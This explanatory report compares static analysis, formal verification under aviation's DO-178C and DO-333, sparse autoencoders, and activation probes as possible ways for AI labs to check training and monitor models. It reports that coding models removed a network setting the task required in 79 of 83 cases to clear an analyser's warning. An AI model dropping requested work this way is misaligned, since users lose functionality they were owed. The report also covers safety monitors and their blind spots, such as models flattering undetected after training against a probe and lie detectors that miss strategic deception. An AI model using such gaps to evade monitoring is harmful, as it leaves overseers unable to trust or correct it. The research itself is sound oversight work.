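Language models can now do much of the checking. At Tencent, the best method combined a model with static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false positives while keeping most of the real faults. The methods Du and colleagues tested cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per warning. If a model removed 95% of the false positives in their sample and kept every real fault, people would spend about 17 minutes per real fault instead of 62. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents an AI agent that also repairs the faults, and tests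 it on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. Agents may also reduce the fixed cost. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether they can write new checks, a job that has relied on experts.

As models write more of the code, they also receive more of the warnings. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran an analyser after each line a model wrote. If it raised a warning, they removed the faulty code, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue. They tested this on tasks that tend to produce code with warnings. The share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, but the model wrote 1.7 times as much text. Two older Qwen models did not improve.

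People tend to ignore false positives, but these models often acted on them. One check flagged a network setting that the task required, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority. Without that setting, nothing outside the program's container could reach the program. Lunghi and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models without the tools that coding agents normally have, so stronger agents might handle such conflicts better.

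Code without warnings wasn't necessarily secure, either. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of using an analyser with each of three models on the tasks chosen to trigger warnings. All 12 combinations significantly increased the share of programs that worked and had no warnings. But when a separate AI judge assessed security, only two significantly increased the share that worked and were secure. On another set of tasks, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs.

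Some developers also use static analysis to train models. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), which covers programming by instructing an AI, describes a reinforcement learning method that combines program analysis with ordinary tests. A model trained this way could learn to avoid warnings without learning to write secure code.

### What an AI lab could copy

The step in model training most like code review is the decision to add a dataset or a reward to a training run, such as OpenAI's reward based on thumbs-up ratings. A probe's warning at that point would reach the staff proposing the change while they could still revise it. A long report on the finished model would be more like Facebook's overnight list. Staff would have to work out which of many changes had caused a problem, perhaps with a launch date approaching.

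A lab could copy other features too, such as reporting only what has changed since the last model and switching off probes whose warnings staff regularly reject. The interpretability team could refit the probes to each new model, so that the people training it wouldn't need to know how. Coverity's trouble with upgrades suggests that the lab should also run any improved tool on the old model before comparing the two models, since a better tool may find more faults in the new model even if the model is no worse.

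But training is harder to check than code. Infer can flag problems in one person's change within minutes, whereas the effects of new training data may appear only after a run that combines it with many other changes. Checking each change separately might also have missed GPT-4o's flattery, which apparently came from several changes together. Warnings about a model also take longer to confirm, because people can't read activations the way a programmer reads suspect lines of code, and the lab may need experiments to find out whether a warning is real.

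Removing a warning is also riskier in a model than in code. A programmer who adds a missing null check has removed the fault, whether or not the warning disappears. If a lab trains a model until a probe no longer detects flattery, the model may have learned to flatter in a way that the probe misses. The lab would need other tests, kept out of training, to check whether the model still flatters.

Labs do have one advantage over Google because far fewer people need to use the tools. In 2014 more than 18,000 people at Google clicked "Please fix" on warnings from a single Tricorder analyser. Meta's post-training team for Llama 3.1 had about 200 people. A team that small could learn to use a difficult tool and put up with some false positives, much as Facebook's security engineers do. Depth of analysis may therefore matter more in an AI lab than it did at Google, as long as the results arrive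 before the lab settles on its training data.

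## Aircraft software: formal methods under a binding standard

Google could decide for itself that deep analysis wasn't worth the money. An airliner manufacturer has less freedom, because it can't sell the aircraft until a regulator accepts the evidence that its software is safe. For decades that evidence came mostly from tests. Airbus and Dassault Aviation, a French maker of business jets, replaced some of those tests with proofs, although no rule required it.

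### How a regulator approves the software

Aircraft makers follow a software standard called DO-178, which isn't a law but is close to binding in practice. The standards body RTCA first published it in 1981, and the current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the safety regulations. But a company that chooses it must follow all of it. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart to the FAA document, a company that prefers another method must show that the method is equally safe and get it approved for each product.

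Engineers first assess how much harm each function could do if it failed. This assessment sets the software's level, from A for the most dangerous failures down to E. At Airbus, the software that converts a pilot's control inputs into movements of the wings and tail is typically level A to C, while maintenance software is level D or E. Each level has a list of objectives. The company plans how to meet them and keeps evidence that it did, which the FAA can ask to see.

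The objectives cover each stage of software development. Engineers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements for each function, then source code, and finally the executable. They check each stage against the one before it. They also test the executable against both sets of software requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs.

They then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has asked for it. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with a different condition false each time. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests.

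Moy, Ledinot and colleagues reported in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) that since the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, came out in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to aircraft software failing to implement its requirements. But they found that projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. In *Formalise to automate* (2018), the Airbus engineers Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues put verification at about 70% of development costs.

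### What DO-333 changed

Under DO-178B, a company could offer a proof as extra evidence, but it had to negotiate with the authorities to use the proof in place of a test. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, allows companies to use formal methods as the main evidence for many objectives.

Its drafters replaced the measurement of test coverage with four activities, because a proof doesn't run the code. For example, a function might limit how far the rudder can move and have a requirement for speeds above 200 knots. First, the company proves that the code meets the requirement and justifies every assumption in the proof, such as the range of values the speed sensor can produce. Second, it checks that the requirements also set a limit for 200 knots and below, since a proof can't reveal a case that nobody specified. Third, it shows that the output depends only on the intended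 inputs and not, for instance, on cabin temperature. Finally, people look for code that serves no requirement. Tools can't completely take over this job, because any tool precise enough to be practical will miss some of that code.

Most proofs are about source code, so the company also has to show that the result holds for the executable. And it has to qualify the proof tool by running it on representative cases and checking that its answers are correct.

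DO-333 doesn't oblige anyone to prove anything, and a company can still meet the standard by testing.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began giving formal verification tools to its software teams in 2001, as Souyris, Wiels and colleagues (2009) describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. The first were Caveat, which proves properties of C code, and two tools that calculate upper limits on a program's running time and its use of one kind of memory. Airbus qualified all three under DO-178B.

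Airbus used a tool called Caveat to replace some of its unit testing with unit proof. In unit testing, engineers run each C function separately and compare the results with its low-level requirements. In unit proof, an engineer writes those requirements as logical formulas for what must be true before and after the function runs. Caveat then tries to prove that the programmer's code satisfies the formulas for every permitted input. If the proof fails, an engineer investigates. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) described this method on a critical application for the A380, five years before DO-333. Airbus later used it on parts of the A350 and the A400M military transport.

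Moy and colleagues report that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, even with the extra checks on the executable, but they don't give a figure. Much of the saving came during maintenance, because Airbus could rerun the proofs automatically after a change. Airbus kept its integration tests, which check how the parts work together, partly because it still wrote the high-level requirements in ordinary language. Souyris and colleagues expected that some testing on real hardware would always remain. Airbus often develops new hardware at the same time as the software, and the software tests also expose hardware faults. A company that dropped too many of these tests would lose that benefit, which it may never have counted.

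Airbus also evaluated Astrée, a static analyser that looks for errors such as division by zero. Its developers tailored it to one family of control programs, and on those it produced almost no false positives, even in programs of 500,000 lines. Coverity couldn't narrow its tool this way because the tool had to handle code from hundreds of customers.

Even so, Airbus was still far from replacing its old methods in 2018. Brahmi and colleagues wrote that proof and static analysis had reached some projects "here and there", with limited savings, because designs were still informal and engineers had to prepare the tools' inputs by hand. Airbus had responded by developing its own design languages, from which software could generate inputs for either proofs or tests. Unit proof could then verify about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied some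 facts about the program's loops. Airbus had missed its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but it expected to save 50% on two medium-sized projects, though it had no firm measurements yet.

### Dassault's month of preparation

From 2004, Dassault experimented with formal verification on flight control software for its Falcon jets. It wanted to check that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred assumptions in the code, mostly limits on the range of a value. Using Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, Dassault's engineers proved about 85% of these assumptions by automatically tracking the values each variable could take, and the rest by logical deduction.

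An expert needed about one person-month to set up the analysis, and control engineers could then rerun it with little effort. They had previously spent about a person-month on each release checking the same assumptions by hand. In the break-even formula, F and c_f are both about one person-month and c_i is close to zero, so n* is about 1. Dassault roughly broke even on the first release and saved about a person-month on each later one.

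That month doesn't include developing Frama-C, which Dassault didn't have to build for this job. A major change to the control algorithms could also require the expert again, so the rebuild share isn't zero. Dassault saved on manual analysis rather than tests, because it had already judged that testing these assumptions would be expensive and inconclusive.

### A compiler with a proof

A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into an incorrect program. Airbus traditionally avoided compiler optimisations in its most critical software, so that the machine code followed predictable patterns that engineers could check. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that the executable behaves as the source code prescribes, even after optimisation. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) evaluated CompCert for level A flight control software in *Formally verified optimizing compilation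 in ACG-based flight control software*.

Certification took much longer. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced on its website that the compiler had been qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. This was the first time anyone could claim credit under DO-178C and DO-333 for using a particular compiler, although Kästner, Wünsche and colleagues (2018) had already described in *CompCert* how it was used to earn credit under IEC 60880, a nuclear industry standard. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, explains in its announcement, which appears in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, that proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the executable. The project called the qualification "a huge effort", which may explain why it came more than 14 years after DO-333. AbsInt now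 sells a kit to make qualification cheaper for later customers.

There seems to be no industry-wide figure for how much aircraft software companies prove and how much they test, but testing clearly dominates. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues wrote in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) that engineers still relied mostly on simulation and testing for verification. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues reported that most avionics projects still used informal specifications, reviews and hand-written tests. If that was true at Airbus, one of the earliest adopters of formal proof, then proof probably made up a small share of verification at other companies.

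### Advice without force: memory-safe languages

US agencies have tried voluntary guidance for ordinary software. Programs in C and C++ are prone to memory faults, such as the buffer overflows that seL4's proof rules out. Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, prevent most of these faults. In June 2025 the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly recommended such languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls them the most comprehensive protection against these faults.

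The guidance is part of a wider campaign, Secure by Design. Some 300 companies had signed its voluntary pledge by April 2025, when its two leaders resigned amid cuts to CISA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). CISA's acting director told CyberScoop that the agency remained committed to the principles while its approach evolved. The former leaders started a nonprofit in November 2026 and argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) that the software industry's incentives still reward speed to market over customers' safety.

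Since 2019, Google has been moving Android towards safer languages by writing new code in them and leaving most of the old code alone, which avoids the cost of a complete rewrite. Memory faults fell from 223 in 2019 (76% of Android's vulnerabilities) to fewer than 50 in 2024 (24%), according to the Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The share dropped below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

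Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single vulnerability, which Google fixed before release, in about 5 million lines. People have also had longer to find faults in the older C and C++ code, and more may turn up in Rust. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used AI agents to find memory faults in Rust's core libraries. But even if the true rate in Android's Rust code were a hundred times higher, it would still be far below the rate in its C and C++ code.

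Google adopted Rust for security and then found that it also saved time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The two groups of programmers overlapped considerably, which makes the comparison fairer, though teams may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. As with Amazon's faster databases, managers could measure the savings. Those savings probably did more to keep the project going than any government advice, most of which came after Google had started.

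### Rules on outcomes, methods and credit

Aviation combines three kinds of rule. An outcome rule, such as the requirement that aircraft be safe, sets the result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. A method rule prescribes the work, such as the test coverage required for level A software. A credit rule, such as DO-333, lets a company use one method in place of another it would otherwise have to use.

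Outcome rules leave the most room for new methods, but a regulator can enforce one only if it can tell whether the company has achieved the outcome. Nobody can observe in advance that a flight control program will never fail. Souyris and colleagues say that DO-178B concentrated on the development process mainly because the usual methods could not prove that software was free of errors.

A rule that requires a particular testing method can make a better method too expensive to adopt. Suppose, for illustration, that the required tests cost $1 million per release, and that proofs would cost $400,000 per release after a set-up cost of $3 million. If the regulator still requires every test, a company that adds proofs pays $1.4 million per release and never recovers the set-up cost through savings. If the proofs can replace 80% of the tests, the company pays $600,000 per release, saves $400,000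 and breaks even on the eighth release. Intel's Core i7 team had no regulator to satisfy, but its proofs also paid off only when they replaced most of the testing.

### The tools came before the rule

Airbus published its first research results on proof in 1999 and was using Caveat by 2002, nine years before DO-333, so the supplement could not have caused the adoption. If anything, early adopters helped bring about the supplement. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists two engineers from Airbus and one from Dassault among the drafting group's members, alongside staff from NASA and the US and European regulators. Both companies already knew how to use formal methods when the group wrote the rules.

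Regulation may still have mattered. DO-178B made verification so expensive that Airbus had a lot to gain from a cheaper method. Souyris and colleagues also report that, up to 2009, every formal technique Airbus had introduced had earned certification credit. The authorities had to agree to this case by case, so credit was available informally before there was a written rule. Without it, Airbus might have used proof only for debugging, or not at all. These accounts come from engineers who promoted the methods, including Moy, whose employer sells verification tools, and they can't show what Airbus would have done in an unregulated market. They suggest that requiring thorough verification and giving credit for better methods can encourage adoption once the tools work, but they offer little evidence that a mandate can produce the tools.

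A regulator could offer AI labs similar credit, for example by accepting a probe in place of some tests of a model's behaviour. The credit would save a lab only the work of the tests it replaced, so a lab with few compulsory tests would gain little. The regulator would also need grounds to trust the probe. It could borrow aviation's approach to qualifying tools and require the lab to run the probe on models with planted faults, but a probe that passes may still miss other kinds of fault. A cautious regulator would probably begin by treating probes as a supplement to testing, as DO-178B treated proofs, and the lab would then have to pay for both.

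## Sparse autoencoders: what they cost and how they compare with fine-tuning

Anyone deciding whether to accept an interpretability tool in place of a test needs to know its cost and whether a cheaper method works as well. Researchers have published evidence on both for sparse autoencoders, which took up much of the field's effort in 2024. A full set of autoencoders for a large model is expensive, and simpler methods have mostly done better when researchers know in advance what they are looking for.

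### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector *x* into a few active features, has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The encoder produces *f*, a list of how active each feature is, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. Each feature also has a direction, which is one column of *W*₂. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activity and adds up the results to get *x̂*. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained Google DeepMind's autoencoders to minimise

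‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Earlier autoencoders penalised the total activity of the features instead of their number. OpenAI's version keeps only the *k* most active features, so it needs no penalty.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, *x* = (3.1, 3.9), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let λ be 0.5 and ignore *b*₁ and *b*₂. The first two features reproduce *x* exactly, as 3.1 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1), so the error is 0, but the penalty for two active features is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The third feature alone, with an activity of 5, gives (3, 4). Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and its penalty is 0.5, for a total of 0.52. Training therefore favours the third feature. If λ were below 0.02, training would favour the first two.

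In a real model the vectors have thousands of numbers, and an autoencoder may have millions of features. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to sycophantic praise. The model normally corrected a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", but when researchers raised the feature's activity, it praised the user effusively instead.

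Researchers steer a model this way by changing one value in *f*, rebuilding the vector, and adding back the part of the original vector that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. In the small example, setting the third feature to zero leaves only that part, (0.1, −0.1).

### What the lab pays for

The lab first runs the model on billions of tokens and records its activations. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, recording activations for 40 billion would therefore take about 0.13% as much computing as pretraining.

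The recorded activations also take up a lot of space. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, each token produces 3,584 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion tokens fill about 115 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues still found the activations worth keeping, because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as running the model again.

The lab then has to train the autoencoders. Each one normally covers a single layer, so following a computation through the whole model takes at least one per layer. The lab will probably train several for each layer, because nobody knows beforehand how many features to use or how sparse they should be. Some of this computing is wasted on features that never become active. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) notes that only 12 million of the 34 million features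 in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet were in use. The paper's own methods reduced the unused share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features.

Then the lab has to label the features, mostly with the help of language models. If labelling a feature takes 5,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it costs about 1.2 cents at GPT-6 Sol's prices. Labelling 30 million features would cost about $360,000, though a lab could label only the features it needed.

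Checking the labels is harder. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" gets a high automatic score, although it is wrong most of the time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores can look much the same for trained and untrained networks, which is a more basic problem.

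A lab has to repeat little of this work when it updates the same base model, but much of it when it moves to a new one. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the base versions of Gemma 3, then adapted them to the chat versions with a short round of fine-tuning. But they trained the base autoencoders from scratch instead of adapting the ones for Gemma 2.

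### From $1,000 to more than $100 million

Three projects give an idea of the scale:

| Project | Coverage | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 study | One layer of one model | 16 million features; 40 billion tokens |
| Gemma Scope | Every layer of two models, three layers of a third | Over 20% of GPT-3's training computing; 20 pebibytes (about 22 petabytes) stored |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Every layer of ten models | About 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion parameters trained |

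In their GPT-4 study, Gao and colleagues plot the compute used to train autoencoders of different sizes as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, on a scale marked from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a hundred-thousandth is $1,000. The scale seems to leave out the cost of running GPT-4 to record its activations, which was probably much larger.

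Gemma Scope used far more computing, even though the Gemma models it covers are much smaller than GPT-4. It took about a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took about 6 × 10²². If a B200 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, that would take about 17,000 chip-hours, or $240,000 at the $14.21 an hour used earlier. Gemma Scope includes over 2,000 autoencoders, counting all the variants, so the average one would cost about $120.

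These estimates differ mainly because the projects covered different numbers of layers and trained different numbers of autoencoders. The size of each autoencoder also matters. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grows roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features. The compute needed per token also grows in proportion to *n*, so ten times as many features require about 45 times as much compute.

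Suppose a lab wants ten times as many features as Gemma Scope's autoencoders have, for a model with activation vectors four times as long and 2.5 times as many layers. By this estimate, the average autoencoder would cost about $22,000, and a full suite with all its variants would cost about $110 million. Better code and fewer variants could greatly reduce the cost of the suite. This range of costs helps explain why one researcher can call the method cheap and another can call it prohibitively expensive.

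Storage adds to the cost. Google DeepMind reports 110 petabytes of data in its announcement of Gemma Scope 2. Storing that much would cost $2.2 million a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte, although Google presumably pays less for its own disks and may not have kept all the data at once.

Even a large autoencoder leaves much of the model unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their autoencoder's approximations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic's largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic said that finding all the features with its 2024 methods would take vastly more compute than it took to train the model, and called this "cost-prohibitive".

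In a post on the engineering challenges of interpretability, Anthropic recalls that it didn't know at first whether autoencoders would work, and that it invested more in infrastructure as its experiments succeeded. The theory of irreversible investment suggests that labs should spend in stages like this. But an experiment can find interesting features without showing that they are more useful than a cheaper method.

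### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. They had GPT-4o mini write 144 training examples for each concept, then applied each method while the models followed ordinary instructions.

An AI judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

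score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. Any zero rating makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the question.

Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each method detected a concept in a passage. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen passage with the concept above a randomly chosen one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

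| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | n/a |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a few added parameters | 0.615 | n/a |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

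Fine-tuning with LoRA scored almost four times as high as the autoencoder at steering. Steering with the difference between two average activations also worked better than the autoencoder, and it doesn't require one. The training examples for a concept cost less than a cent, and the autoencoders came already trained from Gemma Scope.

AxBench is less informative about a fault like sycophancy, because it is easier to prompt a model to add a topic to an answer than to drop a habit it learned in training. Prompting ranked first in AxBench, but OpenAI found that a system prompt affected sycophancy less than post-training did. Wu and colleagues also concede that the autoencoders did badly partly because their automatic labels were poor, with many describing particular words instead of broader ideas.

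Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels help a lot. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active in posts with the tag and inactive in the rest, then kept the 50 best matches on each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the autoencoder's steering score came close to LoRA's score in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

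This partly overturns the AxBench result by showing that some autoencoder features steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features that best matched their labels, and a lab that wants to correct a particular fault may not find a feature that matches it well. Their concepts were also simpler than the original set, which raised the scores for prompting too, while the LoRA score they used for comparison came from the original set. Their method also needs labelled examples, so it loses the autoencoder's main advantage of not requiring a known target. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research.

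A lab might also get some of these features without training an autoencoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but imitate part of a layer's computation, and describes many of their features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise".

### Finding a known concept

Autoencoders might still lead to better probes. If a feature represents exactly the right concept, a probe built on it should need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

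For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with five standard methods and again with autoencoder probes added to the choices. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

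They then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much more common than the other, and randomly mislabeling up to half the examples. They also tested probes on data unlike the training data, such as text in another language. Autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall several promising early results that disappeared when they built stronger baselines, and say they had wanted autoencoders to win.

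In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect users with harmful intent, a task that matters to an AI lab. They trained probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training). The final test used different requests and jailbreaks, and included requests that looked dangerous but weren't, such as asking for a harmful passage in capital letters.

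An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on a new kind of data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's approximations also did worse, so part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

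Smith and colleagues expected the opposite result. They acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not work well. But they conclude that linear probes are good enough for cheap monitoring, and Google has since developed such probes for Gemini.

These two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both. But they had also helped build Gemma Scope, so if anything they had reason to hope for a better result.

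In the break-even formula, *v* is negative when an autoencoder does a job worse than the cheap method. If that loss is larger than the savings per use, even a much lower fixed cost won't make the autoencoder break even.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues deprioritized research on improving autoencoders. That December, Nanda and colleagues explained the wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features. They could measure their progress, but they didn't know how much accuracy a useful tool needed. Looking back, they thought they would have learned faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks from the start.

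The team now starts with a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, and chooses a measurable task on a current model that would indicate progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complex only if those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to about two weeks before looking for a task that can check what they found.

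Part of the reason is urgency. Nanda and colleagues want research to pay off within about ten years and especially value results within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon. Models have also become more interesting to study, since they now show behaviour such as recognising when they are being tested. And in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic got its best results on test recognition with a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not with autoencoder features.

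Measurable tasks have their own risk, because researchers can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly decide to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

Google DeepMind kept paying for autoencoders despite the change of strategy. It released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team still hoped the tools would be useful to other researchers. So Google could afford the fixed cost, at least for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its researchers turned to other work because they expected a better return from it, much as Google had passed over deep static analysis when simpler checks were still available.

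### Problems nobody thought to look for

The comparisons so far all begin with a known target, but a lab can't collect examples of a fault it doesn't know about. Nanda and colleagues consider autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering what researchers don't already know about a model. They say autoencoders revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and helped researchers uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model.

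An autoencoder also helped reveal a flaw in the harmful-intent study's data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harmful intent. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the success of the linear probe that outperformed it.

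Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their data with a simpler method, running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages that produced the strongest response. This is much cheaper, but someone still has to choose a concept and train a probe for it, so it helps more with finding flawed data than with finding an unsuspected habit in the model.

Discovery could matter for faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's release checks had no test for. A lab with an autoencoder for the base model could adapt it to each update and list the features whose activity had changed most. A sharp rise in a feature for praise might have prompted someone to investigate, or it might have gone unnoticed among thousands of harmless changes, as many correct warnings from static analysers did.

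The value of this is hard to estimate. If a set of autoencoders cost $1 million and an undetected fault would cost the lab $20 million, the set would pay for itself by raising the chance of catching such a fault by 5 percentage points. Researchers could measure that increase by planting faults in models and comparing how often people who don't know what the faults are find them with and without autoencoders. They would also need to test natural language autoencoders, an alternative that doesn't require anyone to label millions of features first.

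## Activation probes in Gemini and Claude

Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all built them into safeguards for their commercial models, mainly to catch people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. The labs already wanted to monitor for this misuse, and probes made the monitoring much cheaper.

### Why a probe costs so little

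A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, whereas a separate monitoring model has to read the whole conversation and compute its own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a separate monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost of serving a user.

For a conversation of *n* tokens, the simplest linear probe averages its score over every token's activation vector *x*ₜ before converting it into a probability:

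*p* = σ((1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ₜ + *b*)

The lab flags the conversation if *p* is above a chosen threshold. The probe takes about 2 × *L* × *d* operations per token, where *L* is the number of layers it reads and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. Running a separate model with *N* parameters takes about 2 × *N* operations per token.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a separate monitor, using figures based on Google's Gemma 3 models. The probe reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, and the monitor has 4 billion parameters. The table applies these figures to a 2,500-token conversation, with the same chip speed and price as in the Gemma Scope estimate.

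| Monitor | Operations per token | Operations per conversation | Cost of a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 377,000 | 0.9 billion | About $4 |
| Separate model | 8 billion | 20 trillion | About $79,000 |

The main model in this example has 27 billion parameters, so the separate monitor adds about 15% to its computation, while the probe adds less than 0.001%.

A monitor this small costs far less than GPT-6 Sol, the monitor in the earlier break-even example. A $1 million probe system would pay for itself after about 110 million conversations if used instead of Sol, but only after about 13 billion if used instead of the small monitor. A chatbot with 500 million weekly users who each hold one conversation a week would take six months to reach 13 billion. How much a probe saves therefore depends on how large a monitor the lab would otherwise need.

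### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced fairly large, separate models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers. These models were trained on synthetic examples of permitted and prohibited content. They blocked most jailbreaks but raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

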